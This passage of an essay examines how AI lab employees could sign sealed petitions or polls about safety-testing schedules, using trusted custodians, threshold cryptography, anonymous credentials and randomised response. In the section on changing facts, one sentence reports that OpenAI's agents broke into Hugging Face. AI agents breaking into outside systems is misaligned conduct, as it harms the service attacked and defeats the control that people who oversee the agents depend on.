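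Signers need this much trust because they gain little on average from a genuine contract and lose a lot from a false one. For example, a colleague who values speaking at 0.35 expects to gain 0.015 by signing a genuine contract but loses 0.86 if it is false. If about one contract in 58 were false, her expected gain would be zero, so she has to be more than 98 percent sure that a contract is genuine before she signs it.

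The same formula shows how doubt raises the bar for everyone:

| Chance that the contract is false | Value of speaking needed to sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.33 |
| 2% | 0.36 |
| 4% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| *Open letter, for comparison* | 0.40 |

Cashman assumes that people on a leaked list don't protect each other. This is pessimistic but not absurd, because managers who privately hold 60 names can deal with those people one at a time while the press and the rest of the staff don't know the list exists. If leaked names protected each other as well as published names do, the required trust would fall only to about 93 percent. A contract with three times the gain would need about 89 percent. Nobody has measured any of these quantities at a lab, so the exact figures matter less than how little the required trust changes.

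A perfectly honest lawyer doesn't solve the problem if staff think there is a 10 percent chance that he's dishonest, and he can't do much to prove his honesty to them. It would help more if he couldn't read the list.

### A key that the signatures complete

Encryption makes a signature unreadable to anyone without the decryption key. Threshold decryption splits that key among several holders, and decrypting the signature requires a set number of their pieces.

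In a toy version, the key is a number from 0 to 99, and three fragments add up to it once you drop the hundreds. If the fragments are 15, 60 and 67, they add up to 142, so the key is 42. Someone who has only the 15 and the 60 learns nothing about the key, because the missing fragment could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different key.

In SeCritMass, Breuer ties these fragments to the signatures. A petition with a threshold of 70 has 70 fragments, and each new signature reveals one. The seventieth completes the key, and then anyone can read all the names. No official has to announce that the petition has succeeded, and nobody can then withhold the names.

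Someone has to look after the fragments until the signatures arrive. Breuer gives this job to a group he calls key rabbits, a name from a Barry Hughart novel. Each rabbit holds a share of every fragment, and a set number of them, say three out of five, can rebuild one. Separate validators check people's identities. The engineer would sign like this:

1. She proves who she is to a validator, who gives her a unique number, such as one based on a membership number. She also gives the validator a scrambled fingerprint of the petition combined with some text of her own. The validator can't tell from the fingerprint which petition she means.
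2. The validator splits her number into shares and sends one to each rabbit, along with the fingerprint.
3. She sends the rabbits the text behind the fingerprint. Nobody else has it, so they know she is the person the validator checked, but not who that person is.
4. The rabbits jointly turn her number into a code that would come out the same if she signed again. If the code is already on the petition, they turn her away.
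5. Enough rabbits cooperate to rebuild the next fragment, and they publish it with her encrypted number.

If the deadline passes, the rabbits delete their remaining fragments. The engineer can't withdraw her signature before then, because Breuer makes signatures irrevocable.

A dishonest author could try to hand out fake fragments while keeping the real key. To prevent this, Breuer proposes generating the key in a way that anyone can check, so signers can confirm that the fragments are real and that no single party knows the whole key. This fails if the author controls enough of the rabbits, which Breuer thinks may be the biggest danger. He would prefer the rabbits and validators to belong to an organisation that has earned public trust over the years, but no such organisation exists for AI lab staff.

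Fake signers are also dangerous, because each one releases a real fragment. If dishonest validators certify ten people who don't exist, the petition opens with only 60 real names on it. Validators also know whom they have checked. Breuer notes that they don't learn which petition those people signed, but this is easy to guess if only one petition is circulating in the lab.

Breuer also describes a weakness that could help a manager identify signers. An employee can show that she hadn't already signed by signing and pointing to the new entry that appears. A manager could therefore demand that people sign in front of him, and suspect anyone whose attempt adds no entry. The drawback for him is that everyone who passes the test adds a real signature to the petition. Breuer suggests that the rabbits wait a random time before publishing each entry, which would make the test less reliable.

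### Checking a signature without seeing the name

Splitting the key isn't enough to prevent a leak if one person still checks everybody's identity. If the lawyer checks staff cards and then drops each sealed letter into a box he can't open, he still knows who came to see him.

Cryptographers have two tools for this. A zero-knowledge proof lets you prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp's account of Harvard's work on tools for whistleblowers, gives the example of proving that you are over 18 without revealing your date of birth. An anonymous credential works like a staff card that you can prove is valid without showing the name on it.

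Cashman combines these tools with threshold decryption and divides the custodian's job among several parties. A registrar checks each eligible person once and gives her a credential, ideally before any campaign exists, so that registering doesn't suggest she plans to sign something. When she signs, her device encrypts her signature together with her certified identity and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted record contains an eligible person's valid signature on this exact contract.

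It also attaches a serial number. A credential always produces the same number within one campaign, but an unrelated number in any other. A collector can therefore reject a second signature from the same person without learning her name or tracking her across campaigns.

The collector sends each signer a receipt. If a signature later goes missing from the records, the signer can take the receipt to an independent auditor in private. At the deadline, several trustees check the count. If at least 70 people have signed, enough trustees combine their shares of the key and publish the names, along with signatures that any reader can verify. Otherwise, the collector deletes the records and the trustees erase their shares.

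Nobody in this arrangement has all the powers the lawyer had. The registrar knows who is eligible but not who signed, while the collector sees only sealed records. To invent a signer, someone would need a false credential from the registrar. A thief or a court could learn who signed only by getting both the collector's records and enough trustees' shares. SeCritMass protects the names less well because its encrypted signatures are public. If the petition failed and someone later recovered the missing fragments or broke the encryption, that person would learn who had signed.

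A trustee can still erase one copy of his share and keep another, and nobody can prove that he hasn't. A compromised laptop could reveal what the engineer is doing or cause her to sign a different text without realizing it. Cashman presents the design as a combination of parts that have worked separately, but nobody has yet built and audited the whole system.

### How many trustees would have to cheat?

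Requiring more trustees to open the list makes a leak less likely, but makes it more likely that one missing trustee will block publication. Suppose each trustee has a 10 percent chance of being willing to leak and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unreachable at publication time.

| Who can open the list | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody can publish |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 10% |
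| Any two of five trustees | 8% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Signers in the engineer's department could tolerate a chance of betrayal of just under 4 percent, so a custodian with a 10 percent chance of leaking would be unacceptable. Five trustees, each just as likely to leak, would be acceptable if at least three had to cooperate to access the signatures.

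These figures hold only if the trustees fail independently. Five partners in one law firm would share clients and servers, and would probably react the same way to a threatening letter. All five might also run the same software. If that software had a 3 percent chance of containing a flaw that exposed every name, the total risk with three of five trustees would be about 3.8 percent, enough to use up the whole allowance. Such a flaw is a realistic worry. Cashman notes that attacks on decentralised finance programs, which held about $150 billion in April 2022, have exposed recurring faults in their design and governance.

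Arun and colleagues built a prototype that divides trust in this way for allegations against the same person. They call each party that holds part of the secret an escrow, and recommend choosing escrows from different organisations and countries. They proved that a group with fewer than half of the escrows learns nothing about the accuser, the accused or the allegation, assuming standard cryptography is secure and users hide their internet addresses. A majority of the escrows could agree to open everything early.

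Their system would need some changes to work for a letter, but it addresses a problem that letters share, that timing can expose people. In an early cryptographic design for Callisto, one server learned who was filing an allegation, though not against whom. Arun and colleagues point out that a perpetrator who broke into that server and saw his victim's name soon after the assault could infer that she was accusing him. A lab could similarly infer why a tester contacted a registrar the day after the lab shortened her tests. In Arun and colleagues' prototype, honest escrows file dummy allegations at random times so that a real one doesn't stand out.

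Special hardware can help protect the signatures. Trapp describes secure enclaves, parts of a processor that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner and let a remote user check which program is running. A custodian could then count signatures without being able to look at them. But signers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and some manufacturers' enclaves have had security flaws. Arun and colleagues suggest putting each escrow's software inside an enclave, so that an attacker has to defeat the hardware as well as corrupt a majority of the escrows.

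### Making collusion expensive

Trustees may also be tempted to sell the list. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021) describes a scheme in which each trustee deposits cryptocurrency before the service starts and gets it back once the agreed condition for release is met. If trustees decrypt anything early, at least one of them could take all the others' deposits, so each potential colluder has to worry that a partner will take the money. In the paper's game-theoretic model, rational trustees don't collude. The scheme also has a working prototype.

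Trustees who collude can sign a side agreement that fines anyone who reports the others. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no reporting scheme is secure against every such agreement, even if reports are anonymous and identify everyone involved. It also presents a scheme with small deposits that remains secure as long as the colluders' own stakes aren't too much larger than the deposits.

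Money is less useful against trustees who are loyal to each other. Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, finds that when colluders trust each other and never harm a fellow member, payments can at best limit the size of their group, and only for certain kinds of secret. The engineer should therefore avoid appointing three old friends, however honest each seems.

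The deposit also has to be large enough. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) proves that a group is deterred only if its penalty is at least the present value of everything its leak lets a buyer read. If a stolen key opened one list after another forever, and each list was worth 10 percent less to the buyer than the one before, the penalty would have to be ten times the value of the first list. Cashman's trustees create a new key for each campaign, so a stolen key opens only one list.

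If the engineer's letter would cost her lab $10 million in lost business, the lab might pay nearly that much to learn the names in time to stop it. Deterring three trustees from colluding to sell the names would take deposits totaling about $10 million, and few unions or retired judges are going to lock up $3 million each in cryptocurrency. Deposits also don't protect the list from a court order or a burglar. They seem better suited to commercial services that handle many small secrets than to a single letter about a powerful company.

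### Proving employment without telling the employer

The lab controls most of the evidence that someone works there, so a signer can reveal herself to the lab before she signs. Websites usually check a work email address by sending it a link, but Trapp points out that the employer has access to the mailbox. Logging in with a company account leaves a record with the company. A photo of a badge doesn't have to pass through the lab's systems, but the custodian may have to ask the lab whether the badge is genuine. If the photo leaks, the signer will find it hard to deny that she took part.

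Organisers of staff letters already face this problem. Engadget reported that every signer of *We Will Not Be Divided*, named or anonymous, was a verified current employee. Whoever verified the 200 or so anonymous signers may have learned their identities, and would then have held a list much like the lawyer's.

In 2025, Trapp and colleagues at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built three prototypes for Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech and government whistleblowers act together. All three rely on internet systems built for other purposes.

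The first prototype uses the company's network. Large companies own known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can tell when a connection comes from one of them. To hide the visit, the employee's device appears to connect to an ordinary, popular website, which passes her encrypted request to the checking server. The server then gives her a signed token showing that an anonymous user was recently on that company's network. Small companies may have no recognisable addresses, and guests can sometimes use the same network as staff. The method also requires her to connect from the office, while Psst warns on its *Safe* page that an employer may already have logged a visit from a work device or network. She would need to use her own phone, since monitoring software on a company laptop could record what she does even if her network traffic is disguised.

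Another prototype is a browser extension that relies on sites such as LinkedIn, which have often already confirmed a user's work email address. The extension proves that LinkedIn confirmed the address, but hides everything except the company's domain. The employer isn't involved. Former employees can also use the method if they verified their address before leaving. That suits a whistleblowing service, but ten former employees could then count towards a threshold that the engineer meant for current staff.

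The last prototype asks the employee to email a grocery list from her work account to her personal one. Mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, showing that the email came from the company. The tool generates a random list beforehand, so only the person using it could have known what to write. But companies can search outgoing mail, and might notice if 70 safety staff emailed themselves grocery lists in the same week. The employee also uploads the email for checking, so she has to trust the server with her address.

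Aztec's *StealthNote* describes a website where employees can post anonymously under their company's name. A user logs in with her company Google account, and Google issues a signed token that includes a fingerprint of her message. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that Google signed a token for someone at that company, without revealing whom. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* warns that Aztec could censor posts, because it hosts the site and checks the proofs. Staff at Google and Google DeepMind have a more basic problem, because their employer handles the login. At other companies, the administrators of the company's Google accounts may be able to see which outside services staff have logged in to.

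Ring signatures prove, without a login, that one member of a group signed a message, but don't show which one. The signer needs only the other members' public keys, the openly shared halves of their cryptographic keys. *Mckiev's Shortform* proposes a similar arrangement in which an AI company publishes a list linking its employees to such keys, so that any of them could raise an alarm anonymously. But a lab that feared such alarms would have little reason to publish the list, and without it lab staff have no shared set of keys. *Today’s Ring Signatures and Related Tools* describes software that works with the keys of an existing social network, Nostr, but warns that nobody has formally audited the software and that the network has only a few thousand users.

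StealthNote and ring signatures also hide names permanently, whereas a social assurance contract has to reveal them once 70 people have signed. For a contract, early registration may be more useful than perfect anonymity. A registrar who certified a thousand lab employees last year knows their names but can't tell which of them signed a letter this week. Arun and colleagues suggest that companies could ask all new staff to register with an escrow. A union or professional association could also register people as part of ordinary membership, which seems more realistic at a lab. But it wouldn't have the lab's staff list and might struggle to notice when people left.

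### What the engineer could use now

The closest service already in use is the Psst Safe. TIME reported its launch in January 2025 as an online deposit box for tech and government insiders. A depositor can talk to a lawyer immediately or keep the information encrypted until someone else deposits something similar. She can also store a private, dated record. If two deposits match and both people consent, Psst can put them in touch. It doesn't collect signatures on a fixed text or publish a list of names at a threshold.

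Depositors also answer some questions to help Psst's legal team decide whether to decrypt a deposit, so they still have to trust those lawyers. Trapp's group built a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol to reduce this dependence. It encrypts each report so that only the intended recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted report among independent servers. The servers release their pieces only when enough matching reports have arrived. If the servers collude, they still can't read the report, and the recipient can't read it early without their help.

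For a letter this month, the engineer's best choice is probably an outside lawyer with no ties to the lab, who meets signers in person and keeps everything on paper. The engineer could reduce the risk of a leak by having signers encrypt their letters with a key split between the lawyer, a union and a professional association. Whoever checked the signers would still know their names, and a home-made encryption system could have flaws that paper in a safe doesn't. If her colleagues would give this arrangement much less than a 96 percent chance of keeping their names secret, an open letter might work just as well.

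| Design | Whom signers must trust | What leaks if that trust fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer, union or ombudsperson | That custodian, and its security | Every name | Available now |
| Spartacus.app | Its operator | The identities behind the pledges | In use |
| Psst Safe | Its legal team | The deposit and any contact details | In use, but doesn't publish joint letters |
| SeCritMass | Most of the key rabbits, and the validators | All names so far, or the people a validator has checked | Proof of concept |
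| Registrar, collector, auditor and trustees | The registrar, the software and enough of the trustees | Every name, if trustees also get the collector's records | Paper |
| Secure allegation escrow | At least half of the escrows | Accusers' names and their allegations | Prototype |
| Escrow with trustee deposits | Trustees' wish to keep their money | The encrypted messages | Prototype |
| Rendezvous Protocol | Either the recipient or enough of the servers | Reports, if the recipient and enough servers collude | Prototype |

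## What could go wrong even if the signatures are kept safe?

Even if the custodian never leaks a name, the published statement can still harm its signers. Some may not mean what they signed, and the statement may be out of date by the time it appears.

### Signers who plan to back out

Suppose 65 people in the engineer's department have signed in good faith, including the vanguard of 20, and the threshold is 70. A manager who has heard about the letter asks five loyal employees to sign it too, and the custodian publishes all 70 names. The next morning the five announce that they disagree with the letter, which leaves the other 65 publicly named on a shorter list than they had agreed to.

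Cashman calls such people infiltrators. The custodian can check who they are but not whether they are sincere. The tactic is still a gamble for the manager, because five infiltrators do this damage only if there are between 65 and 69 genuine signatures. With fewer, the letter fails anyway, and with more, it would have succeeded without them. Each infiltrator also has to put her real name to a complaint about her employer, and when she recants, outsiders can't tell her from someone who gave in to pressure. Cashman suggests excluding people who have publicly taken the other side, but that leaves those whose views are uncertain, which may be most of the engineer's department if she has had only a handful of conversations.

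She can also raise the threshold. Let *b* be the size of the committed vanguard, *r* the smallest safe group, and *f* the largest share of the other signers who might recant. If the custodian publishes *T* names, at least (1 − *f*) × (*T* − *b*) people outside the vanguard will stand by the letter. To leave at least *r* supporters, Cashman shows, the threshold has to be

*b* + (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *f*).

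With *b* = 20, *r* = 70 and *f* = 0.2, this comes to 82.5, so the threshold rises from 70 to 83. At most 12 of the 63 signers outside the vanguard can then recant, which leaves 71. (Counting whole people, 82 would just do, but nobody is likely to know *f* that precisely.)

| Share of other signers who may recant | Threshold with a vanguard of 20 | Threshold with a vanguard of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
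| 10% | 76 | 78 |
| 20% | 83 | 87 |
| 30% | 92 | 98 |
| 40% | Impossible with 100 people | Impossible with 100 people |

If the engineer can guess the number of infiltrators better than their share, she just adds that number to 70.

The extra names come at a price. At a signing cost of 0.06, a threshold of 83 cuts the contract's gain over an open letter from 0.09 to about 0.03, even if nobody recants. If people expect a full fifth of the signers outside the vanguard to recant from either kind of letter, the contract does slightly worse than the open letter. (Both figures are new calculations from Cashman's assumptions.)

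The engineer needs no margin if people who recant still protect the other signers. They do if the lab pursues everyone on the original list, since punishing each person takes some of its time and money. The lab might pursue signers who lose their nerve, but it is unlikely to pursue infiltrators, because the manager who sent them knows which names to skip.

### How management finds out

Failure privacy doesn't hide the campaign itself. For attempt privacy, Cashman requires that the employer see no evidence that anyone tried, including names, a signature count or a failure notice.

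Keeping the letter from management is hard when the engineer has to reach 80 undecided people. If each has a 1 percent chance of mentioning it to management, independently of the others, there is a 55 percent chance that management hears of it. At 3 percent each, the chance is 91 percent. If she wants ten team leads to sign, she has to tell at least ten people who are managers themselves.

How the organizer invites people affects how much a leak reveals. A private message shows whom she approached. Posting a web address for everyone singles nobody out, but it makes the campaign public, and Cashman notes that traffic to the site may still identify visitors. The custodian can make the traffic harder to interpret by accepting signatures in fixed-size batches, sending them through intermediaries or adding decoys, but these measures don't protect a colleague who opens the page on a monitored work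 laptop.

A deadline can also reveal the result. If management knows the date and no letter appears, it can infer that fewer than 70 people signed. It can't tell whether 69 people signed or 25, but it may decide that the complaint has little support. Colleagues who received an invitation can draw the same conclusion, which could make them less willing to try again. The engineer can't avoid this by keeping the deadline to herself, because signers need to know how long their permission lasts.

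The organizer should probably assume that management will hear about the letter, and consider whether she would still go ahead. The signers would stay anonymous, but she might not, because somebody had to send the invitations.

### Should people see the count?

A high running count helps recruitment, but a low one can hurt it. The undecided colleague who values speaking at 0.35 will sign only if she thinks the chance of publication is above 30 percent. With a week to go, a count of 60 would probably persuade her, while a count of 22, two more than the size of the vanguard, would probably put her off. Cashman's model assumes that nobody sees a count before deciding, so it can't be used to tell which effect would be larger.

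Suppose the count stalls at 65. Management then knows how many infiltrators to send. It could also restore part of the testing schedule, hoping to satisfy the next few people who might have signed. Even without names, it can make better guesses about who signed. Each person in the 100-person department has a 65 percent chance of having signed, and if management is sure that 20 people didn't, the chance for each of the others rises to 81 percent. If the count rose by four on the evening after a team dinner, management would be able to narrow its guesses further.

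A high count might persuade management to fix the problem, but a low one may encourage an employer who already thinks there are few critics. The engineer can't then take the counter down without people noticing.

The organizer is better off without a public counter if the letter is for a single department. The case for a counter is stronger in a company-wide campaign that management already knows about, because she has less secrecy to lose and more strangers to convince. As a compromise, the custodian could send one notice when the count reaches 50. People would learn that the letter had a chance, and management couldn't follow each signature, but if the notice never came, people would start to conclude that the letter lacked support.

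### Broad wording and specific demands

A broad statement is easier to sign but also easier to misread. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help developing the tools to pace AI development. Nolan reported, roughly accurately, that the signers wanted to be able to slow it down if that ever became necessary. But a summary on the website of ABC11, a North Carolina station that carried a CNN story, described them as urging the government to slow the pace so that safety measures could catch up. A signature under a contract covers only the exact text, but the signers can't control the headline, which is applied to all of them on the same morning.

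Broad wording also makes it easy for an employer to agree. The day after that statement appeared, Altman told reporters that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. That was welcome to people who wanted a common position, but it would be much less useful to the engineer, who wants her lab to change its testing schedule.

If signers can add comments to explain what they mean, one reckless comment could hurt them all. Each signer agreed to the shared text without seeing the comments that would appear beside her name. On launch day, 70 of the 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's copy had added comments. John Schulman, for example, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Breuer's petition lets each signer attach encrypted testimony that becomes readable when her name does. A custodian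 could solve this problem by accepting only signatures.

Specific wording reduces the number of people who will sign. Suppose all 100 people in the department agree that the tests are too short, but each specific demand puts off a tenth of those still willing to sign. One demand leaves 90 people, two leave 81, three leave 73 and four leave 66. With a threshold of 70, the engineer could make three demands, but if she has raised it to 83 to guard against infiltrators, she could make only one.

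People who want different wording might start a second letter. If 50 sign one version and 40 sign the other, neither reaches the threshold of 70, although 90 people wanted to say something similar. Cashman suggests a shared platform could pool compatible campaigns, but it would need each signer's standing permission to move her signature. The engineer could also offer two texts from the start, one general and one with demands, and let people sign either or both. The custodian would publish the text with demands if it reached 70, or the general one if only that did.

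#### When the facts change

A secret statement can go out of date before it is published. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused parts of its frontier-model development, Axios reported. If some of its staff had been secretly signing a demand for a pause at the time, the custodian might have published it a week after the company had partly met it. The signers would have looked badly informed, and the custodian couldn't have fixed the wording without asking everyone to sign again.

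Putting dates on factual claims helps keep them accurate. "In March, testers had two weeks for work that used to take six" remains true even if the lab restores the six weeks in May. The engineer can also tell the custodian to destroy the letter if the lab publicly meets a stated demand. Cashman would have her set any such cancellation rule before recruitment begins. The custodian should be able to check from public information whether the demand has been met. If the rule lets the engineer cancel whenever she thinks best, a manager who identifies her has a good reason to pressure her.

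### Deadlines and second thoughts

A short deadline keeps the statement current and leaves less time for the list to leak. For the department, an open letter becomes the better choice once the chance of a leak reaches slightly under 4 percent. If the risk is 1 percent a month, that takes a little under four months. But two weeks may be too short to reach 80 people through colleagues they trust. Without any deadline, the statement could be published years later, when a signer has changed her mind or is applying for a job with the people she criticised.

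Signatures in Breuer's scheme are irrevocable, and this would be hard to change because each one reveals a piece of the key that nobody can take back. Cashman's custodian counts only signatures that are currently valid, which could allow people to withdraw.

Letting signers withdraw privately before publication helps protect those who remain. A signer who changes her mind but can't withdraw can only recant in public after publication, when the others are already exposed. If private withdrawal cut the share who might recant from 20 to 10 percent, the engineer could lower her threshold from 83 to 76. But a manager could order people to withdraw while he watched. If the custodian confirmed each withdrawal, the manager would learn who had signed, so the custodian should give the same reply whether or not there was a signature to remove.

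The custodian could also ask everyone to confirm once the count reaches 70. If some refused, nobody would be exposed, because she could still hold back the letter. But if 5 percent didn't answer, the 70 signatures would shrink to 66 or 67, so she would need a few extra before asking. Any infiltrator among the signers would also learn that publication was near and could warn management. Letting signers withdraw at any time before a fixed deadline provides most of the benefit without alerting an infiltrator.

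### Different thresholds for different people

The simplest way to let signers set their own thresholds, which Breuer suggests, is to run several petitions with the same wording but different thresholds, such as 10, 50 and 100. Each person signs every version she is comfortable with.

Breuer also describes a single petition in which each person picks her own threshold, the number of signers she wants before her name is published, but it can keep a name hidden even after enough people have signed. Each signer can reveal only a piece of the key numbered no higher than her threshold. Suppose three people each want at least two names, and a fourth wants four. The first two reveal pieces 1 and 2, which leaves the third with none to reveal. Piece 3 stays hidden, so nobody can unlock the fourth person's name even though four people have signed. This flaw withholds names rather than exposing them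 too early, and separate petitions avoid it. The single petition also shows each signer's threshold beside her encrypted signature, so management could see how much protection people wanted.

Signers could instead tell the custodian how many names they need. In Cashman's model, a signer does best to give her true number, and if she is unsure, she can safely give a higher one. A number that is too high can leave her off a list that would have protected her, but it can't put her on a list too short to protect her, as a number that is too low could.

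A signer's caution can still keep her colleagues' names from being published. Suppose 95 people sign, of whom 20 are the vanguard, 50 want at least 70 names and 25 want at least 90. The custodian can publish all 95. Now suppose ten of the 25 ask for 100 to be safe. Without them the list has 85 names, which is too few for the other 15, so the custodian publishes only 70. If just one of the 50 had also asked for 71, the custodian could have published only the vanguard. A single threshold of 70 for everyone is less ambitious, but no signer can disrupt it by asking for a slightly higher number.

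A list of 70 signers may include only one person from a team of eight, and her manager can easily single her out. To reduce this risk, the letter could include people only if at least three members of their team sign. But if the letter needs 70 signers and 74 people sign, including two from each of three teams, leaving out those six reduces the list to 68, and the letter isn't published.

Requirements based on seniority have a similar weakness. If a letter needs 70 signatures from a department of 100, management has to discourage 31 people to stop it. If the letter also needs signatures from ten of the department's 12 team leads, management has to discourage only three of them, and it already knows who the team leads are. The engineer should add a seniority requirement only if junior colleagues say they won't sign without it.

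### Objections from the lab and from people who don't sign

A contract can put pressure on colleagues who disagree. Before publication they have some protection, since anyone can claim to have signed and nobody can check. The contract keeps signers' names private if too few people sign, but once the letter is published, everyone can see who didn't sign it. If 90 of the 100 people in a department sign, it takes a minute to identify the other ten.

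An open letter also exposes people who refuse to sign, and for longer, because organisers can use each day's list to chase whoever is missing. That seems a good reply as long as signers can't prove they signed. The receipts in Cashman's design, which let a signer privately challenge a missing signature, could weaken it because a pushy colleague might ask to see one. The engineer can reduce the pressure by asking each person only once and not letting team leads recruit the people they manage.

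The lab may also object that a long list of names makes a false claim more believable, even though most of the 70 signers may be relying on one tester's account of the schedule. Secrecy makes this worse because management doesn't see a mistake in the letter until all 70 names are attached to it. With an open letter, management can point out the mistake after ten signatures, and the next 60 people can take that into account. Cashman accepts that a group can use a contract to spread false allegations, and that a larger protected group isn't necessarily good for society.

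Signers have a reason to be careful, because a false claim would embarrass all of them by name, but that reason is weaker for someone who is one of 200 and never saw the evidence. The engineer can guard against false claims better by having someone with access to the test records check the draft, and by stating in the letter how many signers have first-hand knowledge. She should also criticize the schedule rather than a named executive, who would have no chance to reply before publication.

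A secret campaign could damage trust within the lab. Safety work depends on people telling their managers about bad results, and a manager who suspects that half his team has signed something may become more guarded with all of them. Colleagues may also start to wonder which of them are infiltrators. People who trust their managers have little use for a sealed letter, but one bad manager can prompt a campaign that makes life harder for several good ones. An engineer with a concern could raise it internally first, without mentioning a letter, and the lab could make letters less necessary by showing that people who complain openly keep their projects and promotions. Nobody has measured how such a campaign affects trust.

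The objection about confidentiality is the hardest to dismiss, because it applies even if too few people sign and the letter is never published. The engineer has to show the text to everyone she invites. If it describes a security flaw, she may have told 80 people about it, some of whom had no right to know, before the custodian counts any signatures. A published letter also confirms to rivals and attackers that many insiders believe the claim. The best reply is to keep such details out of the invitation and the letter, and have people who already have access report them confidentially. A lab that classifies its whole testing schedule as confidential could use the same objection to block almost any complaint, so the objection deserves more weight for a particular flaw than for the schedule.

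The letter may harm people who never signed it. They may own shares in a lab that loses business because of it, or work in a department that management cuts in response. They may also benefit from longer safety tests that they were afraid to ask for. Engineers who think safety tests take too long could use the same kind of contract to collect 70 sealed signatures for shorter ones, and the custodian would publish their names under the same rule.

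## Would a verified count do the job without names?

A verified count would often be enough, if the people who need convincing can act on a number. A board deciding whether to look into the testing schedule may only need to know that 70 of the 100 people in the safety department think it is too short. A journalist will probably want someone to quote, though, and colleagues who hope to act together need to know who the others are.

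The engineer would set up a credible poll in much the same way as a contract, except that the custodian publishes only the number of supporters. In Cashman's version, the custodian receives real endorsements and never releases the names. In his model, the poll can privately gather the same large group as a contract and announce its size.

### Names compared with a number

Cashman's version of the poll still leaves a list of names that someone could leak. A contract needs such a list because somebody has to be able to publish the names at the end, but a poll doesn't. People can vote with anonymous credentials, so their ballots don't need to contain their names, even in encrypted form.

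A poll also invites people who disagree, so a manager who learns that the engineer voted still doesn't know what she thinks. He would know if he learned that she had sent an endorsement to a contract's custodian.

Names are easier to check than a number. A reporter can phone a dozen signers, but readers of a count have to trust whoever counted, and the lab can say that the question was loaded. People also risk nothing by answering "yes" anonymously, so 70 such answers show that a concern is widespread but not that anyone would take a risk over it. However, a poll also counts opponents, as well as supporters who wouldn't agree to be named no matter how many others signed.

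If the statement makes a factual claim, neither a count nor a list of names can replace evidence. If the claim is that the lab skipped tests it had promised, a regulator would learn more from one tester with the records than from 70 colleagues who believe her.

Cashman's main reservation, that supporters don't learn who the others are, matters most once the lab responds. If the board offers testers four weeks when they wanted six, nobody can accept or refuse on behalf of 70 anonymous people, and they can't easily meet to decide. The custodian could run a second poll on the offer, but negotiating that way would be slow.

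### What does each result reveal?

When the custodian publishes a list of 70, outsiders learn that at least 70 people were willing to appear on a list that long. They don't learn how many of the other 30 agree but never heard about the letter, distrusted the custodian or would sign only alongside more people. A few of the 70 may not agree with the letter, if management had infiltrators sign it or a team lead pressured someone to sign.

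A failed contract is harder to interpret. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that 90 people in the department share the concern or that only 30 do. She expects a contract with a threshold of 70 to succeed 40 percent of the time if 90 people agree, and never if 30 do. If she hears that the contract failed, her estimate of the chance that 90 people agree should fall from 50 percent to about 38 percent. If she had expected a 90 percent success rate with that much support, it should fall to about 9 percent. Nobody knows the true success rate, so outsiders can learn little from a failure about how many people agree.

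She learns almost nothing if the attempt stayed private. If she thinks one department in twenty ever tries such a contract, seeing no letter lowers her estimate only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

A poll gives a result even when support is low, but people who don't answer make it less certain. If 60 of the 100 answer and 42 of them say the tests are too short, that is 70 percent of respondents. The share of the whole department could be from 42 to 82 percent, depending on what the other 40 think. Supporters may not answer out of fear, and people who are happy with the schedule may not bother. The custodian should therefore publish how many people were eligible, how many answered and how many agreed.

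### Adding noise to the answers

People who doubt that a survey is anonymous may give whatever answer seems safe. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which lets people answer a sensitive question honestly without the interviewer learning their view for certain.

In the engineer's department, each person would privately spin a pointer. Three times in four it lands on "the tests are too short", and otherwise on "the tests are not too short". She reports only whether she thinks the statement she landed on is true, so nobody who sees her answer knows which statement she meant. If a share *p* of the department thinks the tests are too short, the expected share of "true" answers is

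0.75 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5 × *p*.

If 60 percent answer "true", the estimate of *p* is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.5, or 70 percent.

This protects her less than it may seem to. If 70 percent of the department agree, there is an 88 percent chance that someone who answers "true" agrees. A more evenly balanced pointer hides her view better but makes the estimate less precise. The 95 percent margins of error below assume that everyone answers and follows the instructions.

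| Chance of landing on "too short" | Chance that someone who answers "true" agrees | Margin with 100 people | Margin with 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | ±7 points | ±1 point |
| 75% | 88% | ±17 points | ±2 points |
| 60% | 78% | ±48 points | ±7 points |

With 100 people and the 75 percent pointer, an estimate of 70 percent could mean anything from 53 to 87 percent, so the method suits a whole lab much better than one department. People may also answer more honestly in a larger survey. Cashman cites Fisher and Flannery (2023), who found that each answer can then have less effect on what observers believe about the person who gave it, so researchers can add less noise. He also cites Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), who showed that noise can encourage honest answers but can also leave people systematically misreporting.

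The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019) studied a related danger, that the response to a complaint can reveal who made it. If a regulator inspects labs only after complaints, a manager can infer from any inspection that somebody complained, and he can threaten likely informants in advance. They propose making sure that an inspection no longer proves anyone complained.

Suppose someone complains at one lab in five, and the regulator inspects 60 percent of those labs and 30 percent of the others. A manager whose lab is inspected could infer only a one in three chance that anyone there had complained. But the regulator would fail to inspect 40 percent of the labs with complaints and would spend two-thirds of its inspections on labs without any. A board could do something similar more easily by reviewing the testing schedule every year, whether or not staff complain.

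#### When the group is too small

Breaking the results down by team can expose people even if nobody leaks a ballot. If the results show that all five members of a team say the tests are too short, their manager knows what each of them thinks. Readers can also work out a team's answers by subtraction. If the custodian reports that 70 of 100 people agree, and a separate table shows that 66 of the 96 people outside one small team agree, then all four members of that team agree.

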